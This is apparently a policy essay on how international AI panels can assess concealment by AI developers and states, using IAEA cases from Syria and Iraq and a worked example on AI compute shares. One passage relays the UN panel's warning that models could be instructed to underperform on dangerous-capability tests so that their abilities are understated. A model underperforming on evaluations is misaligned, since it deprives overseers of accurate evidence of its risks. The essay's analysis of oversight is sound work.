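International panels have no evaluators inside AI companies and rely mostly on information that others choose to release. They publish their conclusions to governments with opposing interests, whereas deception analysts usually work in secret for one government, which can act on a suspicion without telling anyone. A panel that suspects a hidden program has to publish the suspicion, soften it, or leave it out.

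### What the panels may request, compel and publish

The UK government commissioned the first International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. An advisory panel of 30 countries, with representatives of the European Union and the United Nations, oversaw the work. The writers survey existing research and consult experts. They can ask a company for records, but no treaty or law lets them compel it to provide them.

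The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a formal mandate but no investigative powers. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. They analyze existing research and may consult outside experts informally, but nothing in the resolution lets them demand documents, visit a data center or question a company's staff. The resolution also excludes military AI, so a frontier project would fall outside the panel's mandate if a government moved it into its defense ministry.

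| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Published research, expert comment | Existing research, informal consultation | Declarations, inspections, samples, satellite images, tips from governments |
| Power to compel | None | None | Access to declared sites, and to many others under the Additional Protocol |
| Subject | General-purpose AI and its risks | AI outside the military | Nuclear material that states have promised to keep out of weapons |
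| Output | Public report | Public annual report and shorter briefs | Public summaries, and restricted reports to governments |

Rules about evidence further limit what the panels can consider. Experts convened in part by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) pointed out that scientific rigor favors peer-reviewed research, which leaves out the most current information that companies hold. Accepting company papers and blog posts would bring a panel up to date, but it would also give companies a direct way to shape its conclusions.

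The UN panel's co-chair, Maria Ressa, told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Evidence of concealment is usually ambiguous, so a suspicion would rarely meet that standard, especially as the panel has two members each from the United States and China. But the panel also says its task includes documenting disagreements, so it could report that a suspicion is disputed.

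### How the latest reports treat undisclosed information

In its first report, published in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set the thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them. The panel also warned that people could instruct a model to do worse on tests of dangerous abilities, which would let a developer understate the model's abilities.

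The panel did not apply this caution to its own statistics. In the body of the report, it wrote that the United States had 75 percent of the computing power of the 500 "largest-known" AI clusters in 2025, and China 15 percent. The executive summary gives the same shares for the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, without the word "known". A figure caption makes the broader claim that the United States has close to 75 percent of global AI computing capacity. The National reported the summary's version, so its readers would not learn that the count excludes clusters unknown to the compilers.

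The panel's list of evidence gaps covers subjects such as productivity, jobs and biological weapons, but not unreleased models or undeclared computing power. The panel may have thought these gaps too obvious or too political to include. The omission still matters because governments may use the list to decide what research to fund.

The two panels also overlap. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and its sentence about developers' goodwill cites the International AI Safety Report, so the two bodies' agreement on that point is closer to one opinion than to two.

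In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticized the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for faulting developers' self-assessments while relying on developers' evidence, without explaining how it corrected for this. The panel could explain this in its next annual report, which will inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*.

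### Why a panel might leave suspicion to national agencies

An assessor that makes an accusation can lose its access. In June 2022 the IAEA's board criticized Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran responded by removing 27 of the agency's cameras from its nuclear facilities. AI panels could lose even more, because developers and governments share everything with them voluntarily.

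Governments can also use an international body to spread claims that serve their own policy. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that seemed to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency soon found they were forged. One letter bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office about a decade before its date. American officials may have been fooled too, but the documents supported a war they were already preparing. The IAEA had staff who could check the documents, whereas an AI panel consists of professors and engineers with other jobs.

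Forgery is also becoming easier. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, explains in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that informants can now use language models to invent plausible reports and supporting photographs and documents. He wants intelligence officers to collect information on how well frontier models perform and on evasion of export controls. If they do, governments will have more tips to pass on, but more of them may be false.

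The UN panel is also politically fragile. The Inquirer quoted an American official as saying the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that "authoritarian regimes" might influence. She also objected to how the UN had chosen the panel's members. If the panel repeated American intelligence about a Chinese company, Beijing could call the panel a tool of Washington. If it reported suspicions about an American company, that would confirm Washington's fears of authoritarian influence. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

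Openness also handicaps a panel, because publishing its reasons for suspicion gives the suspect useful feedback. An intelligence agency that had discovered the Blackwell trace in DeepSeek's weights could have kept the detection method secret and used it for years.

### Why a panel can't take silence at face value

A panel that ignores concealment favors whoever hides the most. Suppose two companies each have ten serious safety incidents in a year, and one reports nine while the other reports two. An assessor who counts reports will rate the second company more than four times as safe, and the first will learn that honesty hurt its reputation. A panel that ranks countries by their published models or known data centers makes the same error, except that hiding makes a country look weaker than it is.

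If judging suspected concealment were left to national agencies, most countries would also have no answer. Only a few governments have the satellites and informants to follow another country's AI program, and they share what they learn when it suits them. The UN panel reports that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The panel exists partly to serve those countries, which would otherwise usually have to rely on what the US or Chinese government tells them.

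These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Publishing the MOM and POP answers about a named country's motives and record would amount to an accusation. But a scientific body has to judge its sources and evidence anyway, and it can publish the MOSES and EVE answers without saying that anyone lied.

### How the IAEA handled Syria's undeclared reactor

The IAEA has had to decide how to use secret information from its members since at least February 1993, when its staff showed its board American satellite pictures of suspected waste sites in North Korea. According to Baker, the current practice is for national agencies to volunteer tips about undeclared sites, which the IAEA combines with its own information before it investigates.

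In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at Dair Alzour, in the Syrian desert near the Euphrates. Syria cleared the ruins and built a new one on the site. No government shared what it knew with the IAEA until April 2008. That month the United States gave the agency photographs, some taken inside the destroyed building, and said it had been a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. ElBaradei, the agency's head, criticized Israel for bombing first and the United States for sharing its information so late.

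The IAEA treated the American account as a claim to test. Inspectors visited the site in June 2008 and took samples, which contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Analysts studied satellite images from before and after the bombing and assessed whether the pumps at the river could have cooled a reactor of the alleged size. Syria said that the building had been a conventional military site and that the uranium had come from Israeli missiles. The agency asked Israel about its weapons, compared the particles with the residue such weapons would leave, and judged the missile explanation improbable.

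The agency worded its conclusions to match this evidence. In November 2008 it reported that the building had features like those of a reactor site, but that it couldn't rule out a non-nuclear use. Syria refused to let inspectors return. In May 2011, having found no support for Syria's explanations, the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Governments had also named three other sites they believed were connected with the reactor. Inspectors had not been able to visit them, and the agency reported that it could not assess what they were.

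The IAEA's 2011 wording on the three sites held up well when inspectors finally took samples there in 2024 and found processed uranium at one of them. If the agency had reported that it had no evidence against the sites, many readers would have thought they had been cleared. It would have claimed more than it knew about the other two if it had repeated the governments' allegation.

The case also has discouraging features. The finding came more than three and a half years after the bombing, which would be far too slow for judging AI models. The agency never used its power to demand a special inspection in Syria. Its board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Council took no action. The agency's careful wording left Syria's defenders little to attack in the evidence, but it did not overcome the political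 opposition.

An AI panel cannot take samples, but it can treat a secret tip as a lead and publish only what others can check. A panel could not have verified an American official's claim in February 2026 that DeepSeek was using barred chips, but it could have asked researchers whether a model's weights might show this, a question DePue's group took up later that year. It should also record every tip, including those it rejects, and let the accused party reply before the panel publishes.

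### Writing findings when someone may be hiding something

A panel should state with each finding how likely its sources were to reveal a hidden program if one existed. "The panel found no evidence of a covert program" means little by itself. It becomes useful if the panel adds that its sources would probably expose a new site drawing 500 megawatts but almost never a secret project inside a known data center.

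The assessment body should also make its findings conditional on complete disclosure and work out how much concealment would overturn them. Some conclusions would hold despite extensive concealment, but a claim that one country's models lead another's by eight months could fail if a single company had withheld one model.

The checklist is fairer and catches more when the panel applies it to every party, including the accuser, the organizations that compile the data and the panel itself. The General Assembly's resolution invites private companies to help fund the UN panel, provided that the contributions are public, so an AI developer could become a donor. The panel can address motives by describing what any government or company in a given position would gain by hiding something, without scoring any by name.

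The panel can assign one reviewer to argue that a party is concealing something important and another to argue that the evidence has an innocent explanation. Each should write down what would change their mind, and the panel should publish both sets of notes. The panel should pick reviewers who already lean toward the side they will argue, because people who merely play a role may argue weakly. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups thought more productively when a member really disagreed than when someone pretended to.

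### A sample finding on computing power

The UN panel's claim about computing power is a good test case because it is important, widely quoted and could be distorted by concealment. It comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues whose list of clusters Epoch AI publishes. They compiled the list from public information and estimated that it covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in early 2025.

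The panel would begin with what public sources could reveal.

| What an owner might hide | Would public sources reveal it? |
|---|---|
| A single site with 500,000 H100e | Very likely, because it would draw about 400 to 700 megawatts |
| The same chips spread over 40 small sites | Perhaps two of the sites, if each had a 5 percent chance of exposure |
| Smuggled chips doing ordinary commercial work | About a quarter of them, by Epoch AI's central assumption |
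| A secret project on chips already on the list | Almost never |

Next comes the condition. Let the computing power on the list be 100 units, with 75 in the United States and 15 in China, and assume that the list is a fair sample of the chips that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute. If the list missed all of them, China's true figure would be 22.5 units, and its share would be

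22.5 / 107.5 ≈ 21 percent.

The low and high ends of Epoch AI's range put China's share at about 18 and 28 percent. The United States keeps more than 60 percent in all three cases. Its share would fall below 50 percent only if other countries had hidden chips equal to half the list's total. Concealment could therefore change the size of China's share without ending the American lead.

The checklist questions reveal several problems. Chinese owners of barred chips have reason to hide them. American companies have reason to announce big clusters early and to keep exact chip counts from rivals. The US government may also run classified clusters that no public list includes. Epoch AI produced both the list and the smuggling estimate, so an error in its methods could affect both. The count is also by location, so it credits the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad to the host countries.

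The reviewer arguing for concealment would say that the missing chips are disproportionately Chinese. Chinese institutions have largely stopped entering new machines in the TOP500 ranking of the world's supercomputers, and Chinese local authorities have approved data centers meant for restricted chips. The opposing reviewer would answer that the list omits most of the world's computing power, including most of America's, for ordinary commercial reasons, so a cluster is about as likely to be absent whether or not its owner is hiding it. The second argument is the stronger reply to any charge against a particular owner, but the first is still a good reason to publish a range for China.

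The finding could then read:

Among the 500 largest AI clusters known from public sources, about 75 percent of the computing power was in the United States in 2025 and 15 percent was in China. If the list omitted every chip smuggled into China, counting those chips would raise the Chinese share to about 18 to 28 percent and leave the United States with more than 60 percent. These figures show where chips are but not who uses them. Public sources would almost never reveal an undisclosed project on a known cluster, and this panel does not assess military programs.

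The wording accuses no one, and it puts the word "known" in the same sentence as the numbers, so a journalist who quotes the sentence will quote the limit too. It also gives owners a reason to be open. A Chinese operator that thought 28 percent too high, or an American company that wanted credit for clusters missing from the list, could narrow the range by letting someone count its chips.
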